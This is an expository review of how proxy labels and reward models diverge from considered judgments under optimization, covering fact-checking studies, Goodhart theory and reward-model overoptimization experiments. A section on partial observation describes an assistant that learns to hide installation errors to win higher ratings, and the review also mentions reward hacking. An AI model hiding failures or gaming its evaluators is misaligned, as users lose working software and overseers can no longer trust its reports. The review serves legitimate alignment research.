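# When cheap proxy labels stop tracking considered judgments under optimization

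## Quick labels, considered judgments and what it means for them to diverge

A proxy label is a quick judgment or behavioral signal that stands in for a judgment too slow or too expensive to collect in bulk. Developers of news feeds, chatbots and other machine-learning systems depend on such labels. They treat a click as a sign that an article was worth reading, or a thumbs-up as a sign that an answer was right. These labels often work while people use them only to describe what already exists. Relying on them becomes riskier once a developer selects or trains a system to score well on them, because the system's outputs then change, and the agreement between quick and careful judgments can change too. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit its best-known wording to the anthropologist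 Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The code repository of *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a research project on this problem, uses a headline from October 2017 as its opening example: "San Juan city council votes unanimously to impeach Trump-hating mayor." Anyone can guess within seconds whether it is true, and the guess has some value. The mayor was feuding with the president over hurricane relief, which makes the story plausible. FactCheck.org, in *San Juan Mayor Wasn't Impeached*, reached a considered judgment by looking up the council's calendar and finding no such meeting, reading the municipal law on removing mayors, and locating a disclaimer in which the publisher admitted to presenting fiction as fact. Gillin (2017), in *Fake blog posts say San Juan city council impeaches Mayor Carmen Yulin*, traced the story to a parody site and rated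 it "Pants on Fire".

A quick label is a judgment or signal that takes little time or effort to give, such as a guess, a click, a rating or a one-minute comparison. A considered judgment, such as a fact-checker's verdict, is the one that the same person, or an expert, would give with enough time, information and reflection. The web page for Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* project estimates that one such judgment could take five hours.

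Extra effort does not always turn a quick label into a considered judgment. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to rate recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. In the first experiment, this encouragement made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false article, a relative rise of 19%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages.

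*Implementing our considered judgment* defines a considered judgment more strictly, as a fixed point. This is roughly a verdict that wouldn't change after another round of reflection, even if the person had equally good judgments about every sub-question. Nobody can collect labels like that, so experimenters use substitutes such as a known correct answer, an expert's research, or the same person's answer a few minutes later.

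### From the reward model to the considered judgment

A proxy is any signal that someone optimizes in place of the thing they want, as when a university counts citations because it cannot measure good science. Training a chatbot can require more ratings than people can supply, so developers usually add a second proxy, a reward model, to the human labels. They collect quick labels, say 50,000 choices between two answers, and train the reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Best-of-n has a similar effect without further training. The chatbot drafts n answers, say 16, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

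Optimization pressure is how strongly either method selects for a high proxy score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) expresses it as the fraction of options that survive selection, where a smaller fraction means more pressure. For language models the usual measure is KL divergence, which gives the distance in nats between the optimized model's output distribution and the starting model's. It is the average, over the optimized model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. A model that stops giving half of its usual answers and doubles the probability of the rest has moved ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. Best-of-n moves the distribution by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000.

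Any single answer now has three scores: the reward model's (R), the one a quick judge would give (Q) and the one careful consideration would give (C). The total error splits in two:

R − C = (R − Q) + (Q − C)

The model gap, R − Q, is the difference between the reward model's score and the quick label it was trained to predict. The label gap, Q − C, is the difference between the quick label and considered judgment. Suppose a reward model gives a piece of medical advice 9 out of 10, a rater with one minute would give it 8, and a doctor with an afternoon to check it would give it 3. Of the reward model's six-point error, one point is model gap and five are label gap.

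The model gap tends to widen under optimization because developers fit the reward model to one set of outputs and apply it to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a closely related quantity, the difference between how well a reward model predicts on its training outputs and on the optimized model's outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a repair, which is to retrain the reward model as the chatbot changes, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble its current answers. It reports clear gains on summarization and chatbot tasks. But retraining addresses only the model gap, since a reward model that predicted quick judges perfectly would still reproduce all their mistakes.

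Adding more quick judges doesn't necessarily close the gap between quick labels and considered judgments either. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, had people judge political headlines within seven seconds while memorizing a pattern of dots, then judge the same headlines again with no time limit. With time to think, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, found the same pattern among 110 people using their own phones over two weeks. A seven-second reading limit raised the rated accuracy of false items by 0.22 on a five-point scale and had no significant effect on ratings of true ones.

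Haste pushed people in a consistent direction. When most quick judges make a mistake in the same direction, the error is shared, and averaging a thousand hurried ratings doesn't remove it. But true items scored about a full point higher than false ones in the phone study, so the ratings still separated true from false on average, despite the 0.22 bias.

Few experiments can measure both gaps. For instance, the scaling laws for reward models come from simulations in which a gold reward model, a fixed model that stands in for the true judge, both supplies the training labels and grades the results. The quick label and the considered judgment are therefore the same by construction, so the label gap is zero under any amount of optimization.

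| Kind of evidence | Stands for the quick label | Stands for considered judgment | Gap it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated judges | Gold reward model's labels | The same gold reward model | Model gap only |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker model's labels | Known correct answers | Both, with a model in place of the human judge |
| Experiments with human judges | Verdicts under a time limit | Known correct answers | Label gap, including on optimized outputs |
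| Crowd and expert comparisons | Crowd workers' ratings | Experts' ratings | Label gap |
| Deployed feeds | Clicks and other engagement | Users' stated preferences | Usually the two gaps combined |
| Ratings of AI assistants | Thumbs-up and votes | Slower or expert evaluation | Label gap if both judge the same outputs, otherwise the two combined |

### Three events that go by the name of divergence

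People mean different things when they say a proxy and a goal have diverged. A small example helps separate these meanings. Suppose the quick score equals the considered score plus independent noise, the considered score and the noise are both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the considered score's variance.

Here the proxy gain is larger than the real gain from the first step. An answer whose quick score is 10 points above average is still a good choice, but on average it is only 8 points better than average. The other two points are luck.

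Agreement on the current outputs can also fall. Across all answers in the example, quick and considered scores correlate at 0.89. The correlation is 0.53 among the top 1% by quick score and 0.46 among the top 0.1%. It falls because the surviving answers differ less in quality than the full set did, so noise accounts for more of the difference between their scores, not because the judges have become worse. Average quality still rises, from 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the top 1% to 3.0 in the top 0.1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this pattern benign, since the correlation goes to zero in the limit but the goal still rises towards its maximum. A falling correlation therefore does not prove that optimization has started to do harm.

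Optimization becomes harmful when considered quality starts to fall while the proxy score still rises. The amount of optimization at which this happens is the turning point, and optimization past it is overoptimization. The worked example has no turning point, but other distributions of error produce one, and some produce a plateau instead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a "weak" Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a "strong" one, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formal version of "strong" is stricter than having a turning point, since it requires the goal to fall to its minimum. A real system could pass its turning point and lose too little to meet that definition.

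### Measures of agreement and what they leave out

Pairwise agreement is the share of output pairs in which two judges prefer the same output. Choosing at random gives 50% on average. Developers mostly evaluate reward models with this measure, which they call accuracy. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

To interpret how well quick labels match considered judgments, we need to know how well careful judges agree with each other. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers research 207 news articles, and the average correlation between their ratings was only 0.62. Against that standard, lay readers who spent about 36 seconds per rating did well as a group. When the ratings of 26 readers were averaged, a random true article scored higher than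 a random untrue one 86% of the time.

The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the quick judge approves, such as the share of false articles that readers call true. It matters separately from overall accuracy because selecting for approval keeps the bad outputs that were approved and discards the good ones that were rejected. For example, a rater might be right about 95% of pairs but always be fooled by a confident answer with an invented citation. The rater looks excellent while such answers are rare, but if training makes them common, the rater will approve a large share of the bad answers while judging exactly as before.

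Each of these numbers depends on both the judge and the set of outputs, so a figure measured before optimization covers only the outputs that existed then. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark's stock outputs can mislead when the model in training produces substantially different ones. A cautious trial run may not expose the problem either because, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a proxy may show no sign of failure under weak optimization and then behave very differently once strong optimization reaches new kinds of cases.

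### A baseline without optimization

Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that looks for ways to support deliberation with machine learning, set out to collect data on how far quick and slow judgments differ before any optimization. Evans explained why in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides on the pilot study. He wrote that optimizing for cheap signals might do well at first, but that the signals and slow judgments "will ultimately diverge". The project tested whether a model could learn to predict slow judgments from many quick ones and a few slow ones, but did not test Evans's prediction that they would diverge under optimization.

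The pilot used paid online workers and two tasks. In the Fermi task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another without looking anything up, for example whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is under 371 miles. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a political statement was true and could use a search engine. Accuracy rose from 59% at 5 seconds to 79% at up to 320 seconds on Fermi questions, but only from 56% at 20 seconds to 65% at up to 540 seconds on Politifact. Between one time limit and the next, 5% to 13% of people's probability estimates crossed 50%. On Politifact, the squared error of these estimates tended to increase with time because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

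Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 volunteers for the main study in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Participants had 15 seconds to give a first probability for a Fermi question, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to give a final answer. For Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Many first answers were 50% and moved towards yes or no with time, while confident first answers tended to change little. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

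The learning algorithms had to predict a given person's slow probability on a given question. Always guessing 50% produced a mean squared error of 0.137 on Politifact and 0.138 on Fermi. The best algorithm, a regression on everyone's answers to the same question, reduced the error by 10% on Politifact, to 0.123, and by 29% on Fermi, to 0.098. It ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person. When the researchers hid nearly all the slow judgments from the training data, which is the situation that matters in practice, the lowest errors rose to 0.127 and 0.112. Some of the neural networks did no better than always guessing 50%.

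These small gains are weak evidence about quick labels in general. To keep the test clean, the researchers deleted most of the quick answers that came from the same person and question as a slow judgment in the test, so the algorithms rarely had the most useful information. The slow judgments were also a poor target. A "clairvoyant" model that always predicted the correct answer with full confidence did much worse than one that always guessed 50%, which means that people were often still unsure or wrong when their time ran out. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models of 2018 could also learn little from the text.

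Evans and colleagues said that their dataset had serious limitations and was unlikely to be a good testing ground. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) for the first half of the year reported that the team had put in a lot of work, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for "relatively little scientific gain". Two of the researchers had also tried to predict the slow judgments by hand and did about as well as a simple model. Ought paused further work until it could use data from its other project, factored cognition, which splits hard questions into small pieces for different people to answer. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) for the second half of the year reported that by December the organization had no active machine-learning projects of its own.

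## Theory: why selecting on a proxy weakens its link to the target

Statistical theory gives several reasons to expect the divergence that Evans predicted, but only some of them involve any harm.

### Independent noise

The earlier example, in which a score 10 points above average reflected only 8 points of quality, is one case of a general formula. The quick score Q is again the considered score C plus independent noise, which averages zero. Let μ be the average considered score, v the variance of considered scores across outputs, and s² the variance of the noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the expected considered score of an output with quick score q is

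E[C | Q = q] = μ + (q − μ) × v / (v + s²)

The fraction v/(v + s²), which was 0.8 in that example, is the share of an above-average score that reflects real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and show that it holds approximately for noise of other shapes if the noise stays within a narrow range.

Suppose both variances are 1 and the average is 0. Quick scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning draft has a quick score near 3.5. On average, half of that is luck, so the draft's considered score is near 1.8.

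| Drafts (n) | Winner's quick score | Winner's considered score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

At each step, the quick score overstates quality by more, but quality keeps rising. With normal noise, quality keeps rising whatever its distribution, so this kind of noise can't make it rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues use the formula to rule out normal noise alone as the explanation for their simulations, in which the true score eventually fell. Either the noise must have had a different distribution or something other than noise was at work.

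Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the result to errors that depend on quality, keeping the two jointly normal. If their covariance is c, the fraction becomes (v + c)/(v + s² + 2c). Take v = 1 and s² = 0.25, which gives 0.8 when the error is independent. If raters undermark good answers and overmark bad ones, so that c = −0.25, the fraction rises to 1 and the disappointment vanishes. If they exaggerate the differences instead, so that c = 0.25, it drops to 0.71. In every case, expected quality is a straight-line function of the quick score. The line slopes downward only if c is below −v, and then selection does harm from the first step. A turning point, where further selection starts to lower expected quality, is therefore possible only if quality and error are not jointly normal.

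### Falling agreement without exploitation

Selection lowered the correlation in the earlier example because the surviving answers differed less in quality. Training can do the same by making all the outputs more alike. With independent noise, the correlation between quick and considered scores is

√(v / (v + s²))

When noise and quality both have a variance of 1, the correlation between the proxy labels and quality is 0.71. If training brings all the outputs up to a similar standard, so that the variance of quality falls to 0.25 while the noise variance stays at 1, the correlation falls to 0.45. Pairwise agreement drops from 75% to 65%, though the raters are as careful as before.

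Statisticians call this restriction of range. It makes a falling agreement rate hard to interpret, because exploitation of the raters' weaknesses would lower the rate too. To tell the two apart, researchers can have the same people rate the old outputs again and check whether their ratings have become noisier. They can also check the average considered score, which exploitation lowers but restriction of range does not.

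*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a similar case from teaching. Scores on two tests correlate partly because some students are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, students differ less in this skill, and the correlation between the two tests is likely to fall even if no student is worse off.

### What averaging removes

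Collecting more ratings per output eventually stops helping, because averaging reduces noise but not shared error. Suppose each rating is the sum of considered quality, an error shared by all the ratings, and an error specific to that rating. Averaging k ratings divides the variance of the rating-specific errors by k.

For example, suppose quality has variance 1, each rating's peculiar error has variance 1 and the shared error has variance 0.25, all independent. The average rating correlates with considered quality at 0.67 with one rating per output, 0.86 with ten and 0.89 with a hundred, and it stays below 0.9 however many ratings are added. The first ten ratings therefore help much more than the next ninety, which add almost nothing. A model trained on many noisy labels can do some of this averaging by itself, which is one reason a student can outperform the supervisor who labeled its data.

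A shared error that is normally distributed and independent of quality does little damage. Selection then improves quality by less than it would without the error, but never lowers it. Selection can lower quality when the shared error is large on a few outputs and those outputs are bad.

### A rare bad output that scores highest

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work by hand, in which a model can produce three outputs. Acceptability is the probability that an output is acceptable, and stands here for considered quality. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that the people who supplied the preference data liked but that has nothing to do with whether an output is acceptable.

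| Output | How often the model produces it | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimization, this is an excellent proxy. Reward and acceptability correlate at 0.88, and when two outputs differ, the reward ranks them correctly 92% of the time. But the bad output has the highest reward, by 0.02.

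Under best-of-n, the bad output wins whenever it turns up among the drafts, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The mediocre output wins only if every draft is mediocre, with probability 0.49ⁿ. The good output wins the rest of the time. Average acceptability is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| Drafts (n) | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
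| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The first few drafts help filter out mediocre outputs, but further drafts mostly give the bad output more chances to appear. The user does best with four drafts and, from 19 on, would be better off with no selection at all, even though the reward keeps rising. For RLHF, Gans shows that as the penalty on KL divergence shrinks to zero, the model ends up producing only the bad output, and acceptability falls to 0.4.

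A rarer error delays the harm but is harder to detect. If the bad output made up 0.2% of the model's answers instead of 2%, the reward would rank 99% of differing pairs correctly. The turning point would move only from four drafts to eight, but quality would stay above its starting level until about 180 drafts. A developer who checked 100 ordinary outputs would probably not see the bad one.

When selection pressure is high, a cleaner measurement of a flawed proxy can produce worse outputs than a noisy one. If each draft's score also carried independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, average acceptability with 100 drafts would stay above 0.85 instead of falling to 0.47. Dozens of good drafts could each receive a high score by chance, and a 0.02-point advantage would seldom determine which draft was selected. Averaging many ratings per draft would remove this noise and the protection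 it provides.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the effects of plain noise "regressional" Goodhart effects. The bad output is closer to an "extremal" effect, in which selection reaches cases where the proxy and the goal are related differently. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model scores length highly, and optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. A "causal" effect occurs when someone acts on a feature that merely accompanies quality. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. "Adversarial" effects involve another agent with its own aims, such as a website owner who studies how a search engine ranks pages.

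### Heavy-tailed error

The bad output in Gans's example has a bounded error. When errors are unbounded, the result of selection depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. When heavy-tailed quantities are added, a very high total usually comes from one extreme component rather than several fairly large ones. If the error has a heavier tail than the target, the outputs with the highest proxy scores mostly have very large errors.

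El-Mhamdi and Hoang compare several error distributions for a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the borderline case, the average goal value levels off as selection gets stricter. If the error averages 0.1, the top 10% by proxy score have an average goal value of 0.90, and so do the top 1% and the top 0.1%. Within each of these groups, the correlation between proxy and goal is exactly zero.

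When the proxy's error follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed, selecting harder on the proxy raises the goal at first. The goal then falls sharply and ends at the average it would have had with no selection. In one example, this happens even though the correlation between the proxy and the goal was above 0.99 before selection.

Along the way, the correlation between proxy and target among the selected outputs becomes negative, for a reason specific to power laws. When the density of the error falls with the fourth power of its size, errors that exceed 10 average 15, and errors that exceed 20 average 30. A poor output needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same cutoff, and the larger the error needed, the further the actual error exceeds it on average. Among the selected outputs, the poor ones therefore tend to have higher proxy scores.

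El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be with such errors. A correlation of 0.9 justifies keeping about the top half, and 0.99 justifies keeping the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These thresholds apply only when the goal has an upper limit. When the goal also follows a power law, the harm can start much later, when selecting about one output in four million in one of their examples. If the goal has a thicker tail than the error, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1, and stronger selection works better. With log-normal error, their numerical results show the goal rising, falling and then rising again, though they warn the computation may be unreliable.

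Feedback between a system and its users is one possible source of heavy-tailed error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose user drifts towards whatever it has already shown. The measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true score of 986, while the best available setting scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the simulation as strong evidence about real systems because it is so simple.

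### Why a KL limit may not help

Developers often penalize or cap KL divergence during RLHF to keep the model close to outputs on which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

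Making outputs with extreme rewards slightly more common can raise the average reward substantially while leaving almost all of the model's behavior unchanged. If the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, rewards above 10,000 occur once in a trillion outputs. Raising their frequency to one in a thousand adds at least 10 points to the average reward. This requires a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.02 nats, compared with up to 1.8 nats for best-of-16. If rewards were normally distributed, raising their average by 10 standard deviations would require at least 50 nats.

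Quality does not rise by a comparable amount. If considered quality is normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can change its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and this limit goes to zero as the divergence does. Quality therefore returns to baseline despite a KL limit when errors make the reward heavy-tailed, quality is light-tailed, and the high-reward model reaches its reward with a KL divergence that approaches zero. Neither the theorem nor these conditions require error and quality to be independent.

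The theorem proves that such models exist, but it is weaker evidence that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. They expect quality to end near its starting level if developers cap the divergence and keep increasing the reward. Quality also returns to baseline without a KL term when someone keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds an ever higher threshold. That result does require the error to be independent of quality and to have a sufficiently heavier tail.

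They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal. The one ambiguous case involved sequences of random tokens, which no working chatbot would produce. They then searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The catastrophic case looks unlikely for those two models, although a search can cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

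### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed error is reassuring mainly when it is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is independent in practice. They suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why Gao's team observed overoptimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

One of their examples shows how little rating errors need to depend on quality for stricter selection to backfire. Quality has a standard normal distribution. Raters judge outputs perfectly if quality is more than one standard deviation from the average. On the rest, their errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 2 and no bias. Keeping only outputs that score above 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74. Raising the bar to 3.5 lowers it to about 0.31, because ordinary outputs with lucky ratings are now far more common than exceptional ones. So raising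 the bar can start to lower quality even when errors have no heavy tails and no average bias. As the bar rises without limit, average quality approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the lucky outputs that clear a very high bar come from the top of the middle range. Either limit is poor, since average quality would rise indefinitely with perfect ratings.

Lighter-tailed errors are usually considered safer, but they can be worse when the error depends on the quality of the output. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a heavy-tailed error that takes its largest values on the worst outputs. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, not just back to its average, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct, the goal falls without limit, even though the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality.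 Only the thickness of its tail differs between levels. A developer who measured the bias and spread of raters' errors separately for good, middling and bad outputs would not detect the problem.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

So far we have treated the error as a number with a given distribution. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives it from the fact that a judge often sees only part of what a system did. For example, a user may read an assistant's final message but not the web pages behind it, and someone with one minute to rate a thousand lines of code can read only part of it.

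In this model, the judge sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The judge's rating is the average value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns these ratings exactly and trains the system to maximize them. The system therefore becomes as good as possible at producing observations that look good to the judge, which may not require doing good work.

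Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all installations fail. A success is worth 5 to the user, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −3, because it takes longer to diagnose. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. Installing normally is then worth 2 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 1.

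When the user finds no message in the log, the assistant may have hidden a failure or may never have tried. If the user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, they rate the empty log −0.6, which is higher than the −1 they give a visible error. Hiding errors now gets an average rating of 2.2, compared with 2 for honest installation, so training favors hiding. With these numbers, hiding gets the higher average rating whenever the user puts that chance below one third.

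Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system's ratings rise and the judge overestimates it by more. Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If an empty log makes the user doubt that an installation succeeded when it did, the assistant gets higher ratings by printing long reports that the user would rather not read. The system gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, which they call overjustification. They prove that the trained system must show at least one of these faults when each course of events produces one fixed observation and the behavior that looks best is not actually the best.

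Averaging over more judges doesn't help if they all read the same log. More comparisons bring a reward model closer to its labels, and theory can bound the reward gain that a given number of comparisons supports, but neither gives the judges more information. Even a training method that knew the judges' beliefs exactly might be unable to identify the best behavior. In the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so only the average value of the two cases can be inferred from the ratings. A method that accounted for the judge's limited view found the best behavior in three of four small simulated tests, but in the fourth it found behavior that still hid errors.

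In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to training signals in general. They treat every proxy as a lossy compression of what people want, so some good and bad outputs receive the same score. For example, a checker that reads only the final answer may score a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. Optimization then moves towards whichever is easier to produce. They also suggest, as an unproven hypothesis, that evaluators and models trained against each other often end up with the same blind spots.

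### Assumptions, and the judges they leave out

| Result | Main assumptions | Considered quality under strong selection |
|---|---|---|
| Regression formula (Gao and colleagues) | Normal quality; independent noise that is normal or confined to a narrow range | Keeps rising, by less than the proxy |
| Correlated normal error (Majka and El-Mhamdi) | Quality and error jointly normal; error varies less than quality | Keeps rising |
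| Three outputs (Gans) | A rare bad output has the highest reward | Rises under best-of-n, then falls below its starting level |
| Power-law error (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) | Goal has an upper limit; error is independent of it | Rises, then returns to its starting level |
| Low-KL models (Kwa and colleagues) | Heavy-tailed reward; light-tailed quality | Can stay at its starting level while reward grows without limit |
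| Partial observation (Lang and colleagues) | Judges rate expected value under fixed beliefs; unlimited comparisons | Falls short of the best available whenever the best-looking behavior isn't the best |

Except for those on partial observation, these results apply equally to the model gap and the label gap, because the mathematics is the same whether the error comes from a reward model or from the people who labeled its data. In practice, the heavy-tail results bear mostly on the model gap, because a reward model's score usually has no upper limit, while a person who rates answers from 1 to 10 can be wrong by at most 9 points. Human error is more likely to cause a turning point in the way Gans's example does, through bad outputs that most raters put at the top. Whether a given model can produce such outputs, and how often, depends on the model and its raters and can't be derived from the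 theorems.

The judges in these models also never learn. A real user who discovers one hidden error will be more suspicious of the next empty log, and in the installation example a rise in suspicion from 20% to 40% would be enough to make honesty the better strategy. But raters might get used to a polished style and stop checking. Considered quality in these models is also a single fixed number for each output, although even professional fact-checkers don't fully agree. Above all, the results depend on an assumption about how human error varies with quality among optimized outputs, and measuring that requires both quick and careful human judgments of those outputs.

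## Experiments with simulated judges: reward models pushed past their turning point

Using human judges to measure the errors among heavily optimized outputs is expensive. Successive versions of a model often differ only slightly in quality, so each point on a curve needs many ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human comparisons. The researchers sampled pairs of answers from a language model and counted the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement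 learning, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The square root is a natural scale because a small change to a model shifts its average reward in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Bai, Jones and colleagues had already found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that reward grew roughly linearly with √KL for much of RLHF training.

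With the starting model's average set to zero, the fitted curves are

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here log is the natural logarithm, α measures how fast quality rises early on, and β measures how fast the gains shrink. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning, which gives the following results.

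| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Back to the starting level at d = | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Squaring d gives the KL divergence in nats. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n near 1,400. The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so a developer who went on to 10,000 drafts would still get 1.22. The gold score would return to its starting level only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion drafts.

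The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats. The formula also fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

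Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. A safe number of nats for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to when to stop reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

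### What moves the turning point

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, however, α stayed almost constant and only β fell, so larger proxies had later and higher peaks. These regular trends let Gao and colleagues predict the peak score from a proxy's size.

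More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once barely helped, reducing the loss from 0.686 to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a similar pattern with newer models, in which a smaller dataset produced a less accurate proxy and overoptimization began earlier.

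Gao and colleagues optimized models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a different pattern in creative writing. Their proxy judges were language models that compared two stories, either answering at once or reasoning in writing first. Under a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first, an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked around training step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter writer around step 320. Smaller writers were still near their best when the recorded runs ended, at about step 460. Under judges that answered at once, larger writers did better. These results don't directly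 contradict the earlier ones, because Raychev and colleagues located the peaks by training step. The 8-billion-parameter writer may have peaked sooner because it changed more with each step.

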